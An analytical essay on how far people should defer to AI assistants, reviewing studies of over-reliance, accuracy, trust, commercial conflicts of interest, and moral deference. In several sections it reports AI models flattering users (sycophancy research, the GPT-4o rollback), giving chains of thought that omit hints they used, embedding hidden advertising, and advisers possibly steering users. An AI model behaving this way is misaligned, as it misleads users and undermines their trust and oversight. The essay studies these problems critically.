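In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems are epistemic authorities but thinks that the usual objections to preemption, or replacing one's own reasoning with an authority's judgment, are stronger against AI systems than against people. Users may treat a strong overall record as a sign of infallibility and assume that the system has already accounted for whatever they know. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained output loses her grounds for the diagnosis without gaining new ones. Human experts hesitate and contradict themselves in ways that others can notice, while AI systems, Lange argues, lack such signs of failure. This describes an image classifier better than a chatbot, which can hedge and give reasons on request, though a fluent reason doesn't prove that the answer is sound.

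Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view, on which an AI's output is one reason among the user's others, often a weighty one. In practice, the user should withhold or reconsider deference under any of four conditions:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which the AI has a validated record.
2. There is evidence that the AI is systematically biased or makes recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
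4. The user has independent reasons that plausibly played no part in the AI's answer.

"Otherwise", the rule ends, the user "defers to" the AI.

These conditions differ less from preemption than Lange suggests. Preemptionists already tie authority to a particular domain, and Zagzebski's justification for deferring no longer holds when the user stops having reason to think the source reliable. Grundmann counts disagreement among experts as a reason to doubt one of them. The remaining difference is how to treat the user's own independent reasons, and even there Constantin and Grundmann make an exception for the person who looks for the comet. They start by presuming that the authority has taken the layperson's evidence into account, whereas Lange tells the user to ask whether it has. Lange's starting point is safer for a marathon runner with odd enzyme results.

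The rule also doesn't weigh all the evidence, as the total-evidence view requires. In the example with 100 questions, a user with a 70% reliable opinion and no special information meets none of the four conditions, so she defers on all 34 disagreements, just as a preemptionist would. Weighing the evidence would also lower her confidence in the assistant's answers to those questions to 79%, but the rule doesn't include that step.

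The remaining difference is in habits. Lange expects users who watch for the four conditions to stay engaged and keep their skills, and a user who preempts has less reason to watch. He also thinks that few current systems deserve deference at all, and that the closest are narrow tools such as medical imaging systems that have passed clinical validation and that clinicians can second-guess. A general assistant has no validated domain in this sense, so a strict reading of the condition about domains would forbid deferring to it on almost anything. A loose reading would rarely rule out deference and would leave the user to judge from experience what the assistant is good at.

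### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

*Calibrated reliance* means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. To measure it, researchers ask people to answer a question, show them the advice and let them answer again. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for such data in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), which have become a standard way to score it:

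- *Relative AI reliance* covers the questions on which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share on which the person switched to the advice.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers the questions on which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share on which the person held firm.

Suppose a user works through the 100 questions above. Of the 27 on which she was wrong and the assistant right, she switches to its answer on 18, so her relative AI reliance is 18/27, or 67%. Of the seven on which she was right and the assistant wrong, she keeps her own answer on four, so her relative self-reliance is 4/7, or 57%. Including the 63 that both had right, she finishes with 85 correct.

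Someone who always defers scores 100% on the first ratio and 0% on the second, which makes him look badly calibrated, yet he finishes with 90 correct and is right more often. A user who caught all seven of the assistant's errors would still have to accept at least 21 of its 27 good corrections to beat him. A user who only wants the answer may reasonably care more about accuracy. She may care more about the ratios, which measure how well she tells good advice from bad, if the assistant might one day get worse without her noticing.

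The second ratio also becomes hard to measure as assistants improve. Here it is based on seven questions, and with an assistant that was right 99% of the time it would be based on fewer than one. Researchers who want to know how people handle errors therefore have to add errors to the assistant's answers deliberately.

### How people respond to wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer on some questions and confidently give the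 tempting wrong one on others.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those with access opened it on a little over half the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right, while people with access got 71% right where it was accurate and 32% where it was not. People with access were also more confident (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny *cognitive surrender*.

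The name makes the effect on accuracy sound worse than it was. People with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time averaged about 51% across all questions, slightly better than people without one. The 80% figure also doesn't mean that participants gave up right answers four times out of five. They answered each question only once, so nobody knows what they would have answered alone, and the comparison group suggests that more than half of those answers would have been wrong anyway. The 14-point drop in accuracy on questions where the chatbot was wrong is a better measure of the harm.

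A second experiment gave some participants a 30-second limit. Their accuracy dropped whether the chatbot was right or wrong. In a third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told after each question whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, against 20% for the others, and followed its right answers slightly more often. So people can get better at judging when to trust a chatbot if they are rewarded for accuracy and get prompt feedback, though it's unclear which mattered more because the experiment combined them. A patient reading a blood test at home has a lot at stake but may wait months to learn whether the reading was correct.

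*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, that measured how often participants declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Each participant was asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. In three of the experiments, some people earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

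| Experiment | Participants | Payment | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 314 | None | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: pre-recorded AI answers, on request | 310 | None | 44% | 3% |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 812 | None | 17% | 1% |
| | | Ten cents | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the payment at each question | 843 | None | 32% | 2% |
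| | | Ten cents | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | 853 | None | 35% | 1% |
| | | Ten cents | 39% | 7% |

Without payment, people with AI answers got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without them, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without. Payment made people ask for the AI's answer a little less often and get more questions right when they had it, but they still declined to answer far less often than people with no AI. The researchers had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining to answer, but the effects of payment and AI were roughly independent.

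Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, this cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was indeed unreliable, but the participants did not know its record. Under the payment rule, answering has a higher expected payment than declining whenever the chance of being right is above one half, so it made sense for people who trusted the AI as much as these participants did to answer. Their mistake was overestimating how reliable the AI was on this kind of question. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

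The result still matters for the track-record argument, which compares two answers and leaves out the option of giving neither. People who see that they don't know something may look it up or ask someone qualified. A patient puzzled by his results is likely to call his doctor, but he may feel no need to if an assistant has given him a confident reading. If that reading is wrong, he has lost the doubt that would have protected him. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast the result with earlier research on advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way toward an adviser's view, less than would have been best for their accuracy.

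### How often assistants are wrong

Both sets of experiments used deliberately wrong advice, so they measure how people respond to an assistant's errors, not how often assistants make them. The harm to a real user depends on both. If a user accepts 80% of wrong answers, an assistant that is wrong half the time will mislead them on 40 questions in 100, while one that is wrong 2% of the time will mislead them on fewer than two.

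Assistants' accuracy varies too much with the model and the question for a single figure to cover them all. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the film questions on three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but were frequently right on the others. The assistants of 2025 had more trouble with news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reported that journalists had found major accuracy problems in 20% of some 3,000 answers from four assistants, and a significant problem of some kind, often with sourcing, in 45%. Newer models have since replaced those, and the figures may well have improved. In medicine, the diagnostic system described earlier, which far outscored physicians, got at least 80% of its very hard cases right.

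The medical figure is the most relevant to the patient with the blood test, but it doesn't show how far he should trust the assistant's reading, because the facts of those cases were already on file, whereas he has to know which facts to type in. If he tells a good current assistant his age, medicines and symptoms and mentions the marathon, it is probably much more likely than he is to read the results correctly, so the track-record argument supports taking its reading over his own hunch. The argument doesn't support taking that reading over his doctor's, because the doctor may be at least as accurate and can examine him.

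A user who asks an assistant about medical results would benefit from first writing down what he thinks they mean. If the assistant disagrees, he should usually still believe it, but with less confidence, and be readier to get a second opinion if the treatment carries risks. Asking a second assistant may help less than it seems to, since two models trained on much the same text may make the same errors.

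## Whether the assistant and its provider deserve trust

The track-record argument compares how often the assistant and the user are right, whether the assistant's errors are accidental or serve somebody's purposes. A travel assistant could list a paying airline first and still be right about nearly every timetable and fare. A user who relies on an assistant therefore needs to know something about who made it and what they want from her.

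### Relying on a thing and trusting a party

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). In one of her examples, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. On Baier's account, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, accepting that they could do harm and expecting them not to.

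The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the person or institution. She has long objected to campaigns to "restore trust" in professions and governments, because more trust is an improvement only when those who receive it are trustworthy. A survey showing that most users trust their assistant is therefore not evidence that they should.

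It isn't obvious that anyone can trust software in Baier's sense. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) report that some philosophers call this a category error, because AI systems lack the motives and commitments that trust is about. Manzini and colleagues reply first that AI systems are opaque and hard to predict, and that uncertainty is part of every trusting relationship. This seems weak, because an old car is also hard to predict, and people don't feel betrayed when it fails to start. Their second reply is that people can trust an AI system indirectly, by trusting those who designed and tested it. This is enough for most purposes, because a company can make commitments to its users and break them.

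### Competence and alignment

Manzini and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind and Google Research, set four conditions for well-directed trust in an assistant. The assistant must be able to do what it is supposed to do and be aligned with the user's values and interests. Its developer must be competent to build such an assistant and have the motives and commitments to do so.

An assistant can meet some of these conditions and fail others. If a developer trains a medical assistant on a forum where laypeople discuss their symptoms, it may give fluent but unsafe advice that the developer never intended. A holiday assistant may book exactly the flights its developer wants, from companies that have paid to be chosen, while the user thinks of it as a friend who knows her tastes. Manzini and colleagues also point out that a person who asks for medical advice may assume that the assistant is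 committed to her health, because doctors' professional duties have led patients to expect such commitment.

The account is unclear about cases where a user's preferences and interests diverge. Someone who wants messages that will win back a partner by tonight may be better off with an honest conversation next week, and "aligned with the user" could mean serving either the preference or the interest. Manzini and colleagues leave open whose values an assistant should follow when a user's own are harmful.

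They also use "justified" in an undemanding sense. Trust is justified if the user's evidence gives her good reasons to believe that the assistant is trustworthy. So the account depends heavily on what evidence an ordinary user can get.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and he identified five kinds of evidence the novice might use.

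| Goldman's evidence | What a user has about an assistant |
|---|---|
| The arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' | Arguments on request, but usually no rival |
| Whether other experts agree | Answers from other assistants, which may share the same errors |
| Appraisals by people able to judge experts, including credentials | Benchmark scores and some outside testing, but no licence |
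| The experts' interests and biases | The knowledge that a company wants customers, and few specifics |
| The experts' track records | Personal experience, which is informative only for some tasks |

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. A layperson who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the predicted eclipse happens. The programmer can check the assistant in a similar way whenever she runs her software, but the patient with the blood test would mostly be judging the assistant by its record on other questions.

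A user's past experience may also be with a different version of the assistant. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), on 10 January 2026 the company shortened the time that one of its models spent on answers, and by mistake also shortened it for users who had chosen the "Extended" setting. It restored that setting on 4 February. In March it retired a group of models and moved existing conversations onto newer ones. Newer models are usually better, but a user's experience with the old model is weaker evidence about the new one than she thinks.

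Goldman was wary of treating the number of people who agree as evidence. If a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. The same applies to agreement among assistants whose makers trained them on the same text.

### Visible reasoning

Goldman's novice can watch two experts argue and notice which one has answers to the other's objections, even without following the details. He warned that the novice may mistake a polished manner for this ability. Many assistants now show the user a *chain of thought*, the text a model writes before its answer, or a summary of it. This looks like the kind of evidence the novice needs.

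Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that an assistant's chain of thought often misleads users. It uses phrases that a person would use when thinking aloud, for example to reconsider an assumption. In their view, these phrases make the assistant look like something that could have judgment. That alone doesn't make users defer to it, but they do if they also believe its judgment is better than their own.

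The reasoning steps a model displays may not be the ones that produced its answer. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) by slipping hints into questions and checking whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the figures for current ones may differ.

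Lack and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, and they describe the evidence from everyday use as largely anecdotal. The studies they cite mostly concern kinds of explanation other than visible reasoning. In one, clinicians saw an AI system's explanation contradict known medical facts, and some concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations written by a language model made laypeople more likely to go along with wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better. In a third, people trusted answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. These studies make it plausible that visible reasoning increases misplaced deference, but they don't show by how much. The dermatology result suggests that the effect is larger for people who know less, who also have the most reason to consult an assistant.

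Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be discouraged from asking assistants to give reasons for their answers. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, go the other way. They hold that an AI agent deserves trust as a source of knowledge only if it meets three requirements:

1. *Demonstrable competence*, tested field by field against agreed thresholds, and including the ability to tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation.
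2. *Falsifiability*, meaning that the agent gives its evidence, and the conditions under which its conclusion would fail, in a form that lets someone prove it wrong.
3. *Epistemically virtuous behaviour*, such as truthfulness, honesty about the limits of its knowledge and readiness to revise an answer.

They accept that current chains of thought are often rationalisations and that an explanation can create misplaced confidence. The two papers agree about this danger but differ over the remedy. The objection doesn't seem to apply to part of what Marchal and colleagues ask for. If an assistant warns the patient who ran a marathon that its reading of his liver enzymes would not hold after recent hard exercise, he knows to mention the race. The warning is useful to him whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer. A long account of how the assistant weighed several enzymes would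 mostly make it seem thorough to him.

### Conflicts of interest

Of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, the one about interests and biases is where users of commercial assistants know least.

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received sycophantic answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This is a serious problem for any test of trustworthiness based on users' impressions, because the sycophancy itself raised their trust.

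It also gives companies a motive, or at least a temptation. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of release because it made the model too flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that held sycophancy in check. This could have happened without anyone intending it. The conflict has a limit, though, because the flattery embarrassed OpenAI, and a company that wants to keep customers for years has some reason to avoid it.

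A provider may also gain from longer conversations. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in ChatGPT's answers, giving "You'll never believe…" as an example. The company didn't explain what caused the phrasing, but such phrases invite users to ask another question whether or not they need to.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and promised that they would not influence its answers. Users would find it hard to notice if a provider broke such a promise. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use chatbots, some of which embedded product advertisements in their answers. Participants struggled to spot the advertisements and rated answers with unlabelled ones more highly. When they learned about the advertisements, they found the practice manipulative.

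The last conflict involves a third party. Many assistants on shop and bank websites are models that the business rents from a company like OpenAI and steers with written instructions that customers don't see. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks a business's instructions above the user's and OpenAI's own fixed rules above both. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know such instructions exist and that their goals may differ from the business's. It commits to being open about the important rules in its own products and encourages businesses to do the same, "though we do not require it".

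OpenAI gives businesses this latitude on the grounds that those that restrict users too much will lose out to competitors. That is plausible for restrictions, since customers notice when an assistant refuses to help, but less plausible for steering. If a pharmacy chain told its assistant to favour the chain's own supplements, a customer with a low iron reading would see the recommendation but not the instruction behind it.

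### What the providers promise

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its assistant. In it, Anthropic accepts that people may rely on sources they can't check, as they do on a good doctor, an encyclopedia or an expert. But it requires the source to be reliable and the user's trust to be "suitably sensitive to this reliability", so that she would trust the source less if it became less reliable.

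This requires more than an accurate assistant. A user who would believe any assistant that sounded confident fails the second condition even if hers is excellent. The people in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, whose confidence did not fall significantly as their chatbot's wrong answers increased, would also fail it. Anthropic wants Claude to help create conditions in which people's trust responds to whether it is warranted, but Claude can't do this alone. Users also need test results, news of failures and the chance to compare assistants.

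Anthropic gives Claude a rule of thumb for recognizing manipulation. Influencing someone in a way Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that the person would be upset to discover, is a warning sign. This would rule out hidden advertising but do less against flattery, since many people enjoy being flattered and some don't mind even when they know it is flattery.

OpenAI's promises are more specific. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. But under the October 2025 Model Spec, that instruction can come from a business as well as from the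 user, within the limits of OpenAI's fixed rules and usage policies.

OpenAI has kept revising the document. In October 2025 it added a rule against language that encourages isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, and businesses can't override that rule. In August 2026 it added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and clarified how assistants should handle false premises in a user's question.

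### Who can check

OpenAI says the Model Spec is partly a target that its models don't yet fully meet. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The tests use a small number of scenarios to cover as many of the Spec's rules as possible, so a score of 87% doesn't mean that 13% of ordinary conversations break a rule. OpenAI also wrote the rules, chose the scenarios and published the scores.

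Outsiders can do some of this work. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' published specifications, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20% between providers. Anyone with access to a model can run such a test, because it needs only the model's answers. But a promise not to optimise for revenue is about how the company trains its models. An outsider could see answers that favour an advertiser without knowing whether the company intended them, and a subtle bias might not show up in a few hundred test questions.

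Patients have better protection against conflicts of interest than users of AI assistants do. In the United States, drug and device manufacturers must report most payments they make to doctors, which the government publishes in a searchable database. Federal law also forbids doctors to accept payment for prescribing a drug covered by a federal programme such as Medicare. Investigators can demand records, and courts can make doctors testify. Conflicts remain, and many American doctors still accept meals and fees from manufacturers. But patients don't have to rely on the doctor's word, and doctors who break the rules may be fined, lose their licence or go to prison.

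Manzini and colleagues use the term *confidence* for reliance on credentials, norms and laws. A patient who meets a doctor for the first time knows nothing about her motives, and relies on her certificates and the professional norms and laws that govern her. They recommend giving users similar grounds for relying on assistants, through outside auditors, regulators and ways to seek redress, because commercial pressure can undermine a company's internal safeguards. They note that a company's reputation improves as soon as it makes a commitment, and that it seldom suffers much for breaking one. Marchal and colleagues add that the public should help decide how much error is acceptable in fields such as medicine and law, and that companies should keep public logs of significant changes to their models.

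Existing law offers some protection. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers, and a published promise that the company knowingly broke would be a natural basis for a case. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. Enforcement in both cases depends on someone discovering the deception or manipulation, which is hardest when the influence is slight and each user sees only their own conversations.

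Publishing more documents won't close this gap by itself. O'Neill has argued that openness does little for trust when the audience can't assess what it receives. In a related criticism, the legal scholar Shany argues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that if Anthropic considered its constitution inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version better suited to them.

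The woman with mild dementia is the most vulnerable, since she may not notice that an assistant has begun to steer her. Whoever helps her choose one could test its arithmetic on a few old bills, but they would probably learn more by finding out who pays for it. An assistant that a lender supplies for free may add up her bills correctly and still suggest a loan when she runs short.

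## Whether accurate advice can still disempower

Suppose the woman with dementia has an assistant with no lender behind it. It adds up her bills correctly, flags the ones it is unsure about, and comes from a company that wants only her subscription. More generally, suppose that an assistant is accurate, well calibrated and well meaning, and that its user defers to it exactly as much as its accuracy warrants. On an outcome-based definition, such a user is hardly disempowered, because most of what she believes is true and most of what she does serves her purposes. Several philosophers have given reasons to think she could still lose something.

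### Knowing without understanding

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard illustrates the difference between knowing and understanding with a house fire. A fire officer correctly tells the owner that faulty wiring caused the fire, and the owner tells his young son. The boy now knows why the house burned down, but he doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, breaks understanding down into abilities. She had moral claims in mind, but her list fits other claims too. Someone who understands why a claim *p* is true, where *q* is the reason, can normally do six things:

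1. follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in their own words;
3. conclude from *q* that *p* is true, or probably true;
4. draw a similar conclusion, *p′*, from a similar reason, *q′*;
5. give *q* as the explanation on learning that *p*;
6. give *q′* as the explanation on learning that *p′*.

The patient who ran a marathon two days before his blood test can manage the third and fifth items from memory once an assistant has told him that the race raised his liver enzymes. He will probably fail the fourth. If he carries furniture upstairs the weekend before next year's test, he may not realize that this matters. Someone who knew that strained muscles release some of the same enzymes would realize it at once.

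This is partly a delayed loss of accuracy, which an assistant could largely prevent by always asking about recent exertion. That would still leave the view that understanding is worth having for its own sake. In Pritchard's version of this view, understanding is a person's own achievement in a way that knowledge taken on someone else's word need not be.

Hardwig's layman is a good counterexample to the claim that relying on accurate advice without understanding it diminishes a person. He doesn't understand why his heartbeat is irregular, and if that diminished him, nearly everyone would be diminished in nearly every subject. Understanding also takes time, so a patient who spends a month learning about liver enzymes has a month less to learn about whatever else interests him.

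Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, is more worried about whole societies. When a source is reliably correct, people have less reason to find out why its answers are correct, and if enough of them stop trying, fewer people can explain or defend what everyone believes. This is a problem for Hardwig's reply, because his chain of testimony has to end with someone who has the evidence. But Hila lets people who lack the grounds for a belief check that their source is reliable instead. The duty to do one or the other applies only within their own domains of competence. That would excuse the patient but not the programmer, whose customers assume that she knows why her software is safe.

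Users can also ask an assistant for reasons. Hills thinks people rarely acquire understanding just by being told, because understanding involves abilities that take practice, but *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can convey moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than merely deferential. A patient who asks why exercise affects the test, tries out a new example and lets the assistant correct him is getting some of the practice Hills has in mind. Whether accurate advice deprives him of understanding therefore depends a good deal on what he does after he gets it.

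### Google Morals

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines a phone app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. He is happy to depend on the maps, but he thinks something would be wrong if he asked the app whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the suffering of the animal and simply believed its answer. He thinks this would be so even if moral questions have objective answers and the source is an expert. By deference he means a belief that continues to rest on the fact that someone else holds it. A person who asks for advice, sees the reason behind it and adopts that reason isn't deferring in this sense.

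*The puzzle of pure moral deference* (Sarah McGrath, 2009) explains why it is odd to find moral deference strange. If there are moral facts, some people should be better placed than others to discover them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer.

One explanation for why moral deference seems troubling is that nobody can tell who the moral experts are, but Howell doesn't think this is enough. Almost everyone agrees that torturing people for fun is wrong, yet a man who believed it only on someone's word would be more troubling than one who deferred on a controversial question. Howell also imagines a man with amnesia who learns what he used to believe. If he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should believe it again. But if he used to think abortion was wrong, it seems a mistake to readopt that view for this reason alone, though he has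 no reason to suspect his former self of lying.

Hills argues that a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. On her view, a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to acts rightly, but his action has no moral worth because he didn't respond to the reasons for it. Howell puts more weight on character. Someone may learn from a reliable source that she should give more to the needy, believe it, and still feel no inclination to give anything.

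Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, thinks that the usual examples are misleading. In one of them, Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save the child. The disturbing thing is that Sam needs to ask. Her own examples are more ordinary:

- A couple wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer of their two families to pay more towards their wedding. They ask a friend, because they stand to gain from one of the answers.
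- A journalist going to a dangerous area asks a friend whether avoiding her family's questions would amount to lying.

Sliwa adds that some people are better at recognizing unfairness, much as some doctors are better at reading X-rays, because they have had more practice.

David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that people have a duty to minimize their risk of doing wrong, so a person with access to a better judge may be obliged to defer. This is a strong argument because moral mistakes often harm other people. A manager who insists on deciding a dismissal himself, when he knows someone fairer, puts an employee's job at risk.

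Hills thinks that deferring is usually less than ideal but not always unacceptable, and that some people would do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, looks at how long the deference lasts. Nobody would mind if a person relied for 20 years on a friend's account of where arctic foxes live. It would be disappointing if, after 20 years, she still believed that hunting them to extinction was wrong only because the friend had said so. Knutzen concludes that how people first acquire a moral belief matters much less than what sustains it. He makes allowances for people who can't reflect on their moral beliefs or who have more important things to do.

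The main worry about an accurate moral adviser seems to be the habit of relying on it, rather than any one answer. It isn't alarming if someone asks an assistant whether a joke was cruel and believes the answer. It would be more worrying if they asked every week for ten years and still couldn't say what makes a joke cruel.

The worry also depends on what the user wants from the assistant. Howell sees no special problem in relying on someone else for the facts behind a moral question, such as whether an animal can suffer. He is somewhat uneasy about a person who asks a priest to work out what her own values imply, and most uneasy about one who adopts a new value only because the priest holds it.

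### When there is nothing to be accurate about

These philosophers mostly assume that moral questions have correct answers. Many personal choices that people bring to an assistant have no correct answer, or at least none until the person has chosen. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, mentions someone deciding whether to pursue philosophy, law or botany. He uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a *hard choice*, where the options are on a par and learning more would not settle the matter. The person makes one option right by committing to it.

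An assistant might be right about 95% of blood tests, but it could be accurate about hard choices only in the sense of predicting what the person would choose. Bioethicists have proposed making such predictions for patients who are unconscious or otherwise unable to decide. Doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would have wanted, and a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives got this right about 68% of the time. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, software that would use survey data to estimate, from a patient's age, sex and other characteristics, which treatment the patient would want. Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in 2024, which would use a language model trained on material the patient had produced.

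If such software were right 80% of the time, 12 more patients in every 100 would get the treatment they would have chosen. Critics of the survey-based version object that it ignores the patient's own reasons. Since most men of 80 would refuse a ventilator, it might predict that a particular 80-year-old would too, and be right only by coincidence because his reasons are religious. The personalised version partly meets this objection. Nobody can ask the patient, so the alternative is often a relative's guess.

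The case for relying on a prediction is much weaker when the patient can speak. Even if a predictor were right 99% of the time about whether patients would agree to an operation, the surgeon would still have to ask. This patient might be the one in a hundred it gets wrong, or he might change his mind while thinking it over. And even if the software correctly predicts that he would agree, the surgeon's permission to operate comes only from the patient's actual agreement.

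Lang proposes AI advisers for people who can speak for themselves. Each adviser would keep one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, and would give advice that brings her closer to the second. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian wants to give up meat again. A host offers her meat, the adviser reminds her of her aim, and she answers that she no longer cares about it. The adviser may have misjudged her from the start, she may really have changed, or she may be making an excuse. Lang's *Anchoring Problem* is whether the adviser should hold her to her earlier values or follow her latest ones.

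His solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user owe each other reasons. The adviser would ask what had changed, and the more sudden and significant the change, the better the explanation it would expect before updating its model of her. It couldn't veto her choice of dinner. Queloz (2025) argues that both personalised and general moral advisers face a deeper limit because values don't form a tidy system. If so, knowing most of a person's values may not be enough to work out what she should think about the next question.

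### The kindly master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit gives the example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he wished and nothing would stop him. He calls this *domination*, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. He counts manipulation as a kind of interference.

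The company behind an excellent assistant has some of the power of a kindly master. It can change the assistant overnight, as OpenAI did when it mistakenly reduced the time one of its models spent on answers. The more questions a user leaves to the assistant, the more of her beliefs and choices the company could influence. The company's good record is evidence that it won't abuse this power, but she would still depend on its goodwill.

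Queloz raised a similar concern about Lang's advisers in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025). He starts from Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear", which puts preventing the worst abuses of power ahead of achieving the greatest good. He warns that someone could manipulate users through personalised advisers. He also warns that the user and the adviser are unequal partners in co-reasoning. If they disagree about what the user really values, the adviser can cite 132 earlier occasions on which she felt differently, and she may find that hard to dispute.

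Lang responds in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025) that strong evidence should be hard to resist. He thinks that if 30 friends and relatives, or her own journal, showed the same pattern, she ought to take it seriously. This is a fair reply if the adviser's record is complete and honest. But she can't easily check which occasions an adviser has left out, whereas she can reread her journal, and 30 friends would be unlikely to leave out the same things. The 132 occasions are also evidence only about the past, and she might have changed her mind that morning.

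On manipulation, Lang replies that a properly designed adviser would take in information only from its user, so outsiders would have almost no way to steer it. The exception is a few basic assumptions about logic, evidence and how values change, which developers would have to build in and could disclose. He treats making companies follow this design as "a separate matter" and admits that it would be hard to verify. For Pettit this is the main issue, because a master who promises never to interfere is still a master if nobody can hold him to his promise. Lang ends by agreeing with Queloz that preventing domination should come before helping users fulfil their aspirations. He also supports letting the public contest the norms that advisers follow, with some reservations about how far democratic control should go.

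Queloz also worries that personal advice can turn political problems into private ones. A tenant who asks how to sleep better in a damp flat might get excellent advice about sleep and never think of joining other tenants to demand repairs. Lang replies that this depends on the user's values, since a politically minded person could use the same adviser to think about politics. That is true, but Queloz has most reason to worry about people who have never thought of their problem as political, and an adviser that works only from their existing values has little reason to suggest that it is.

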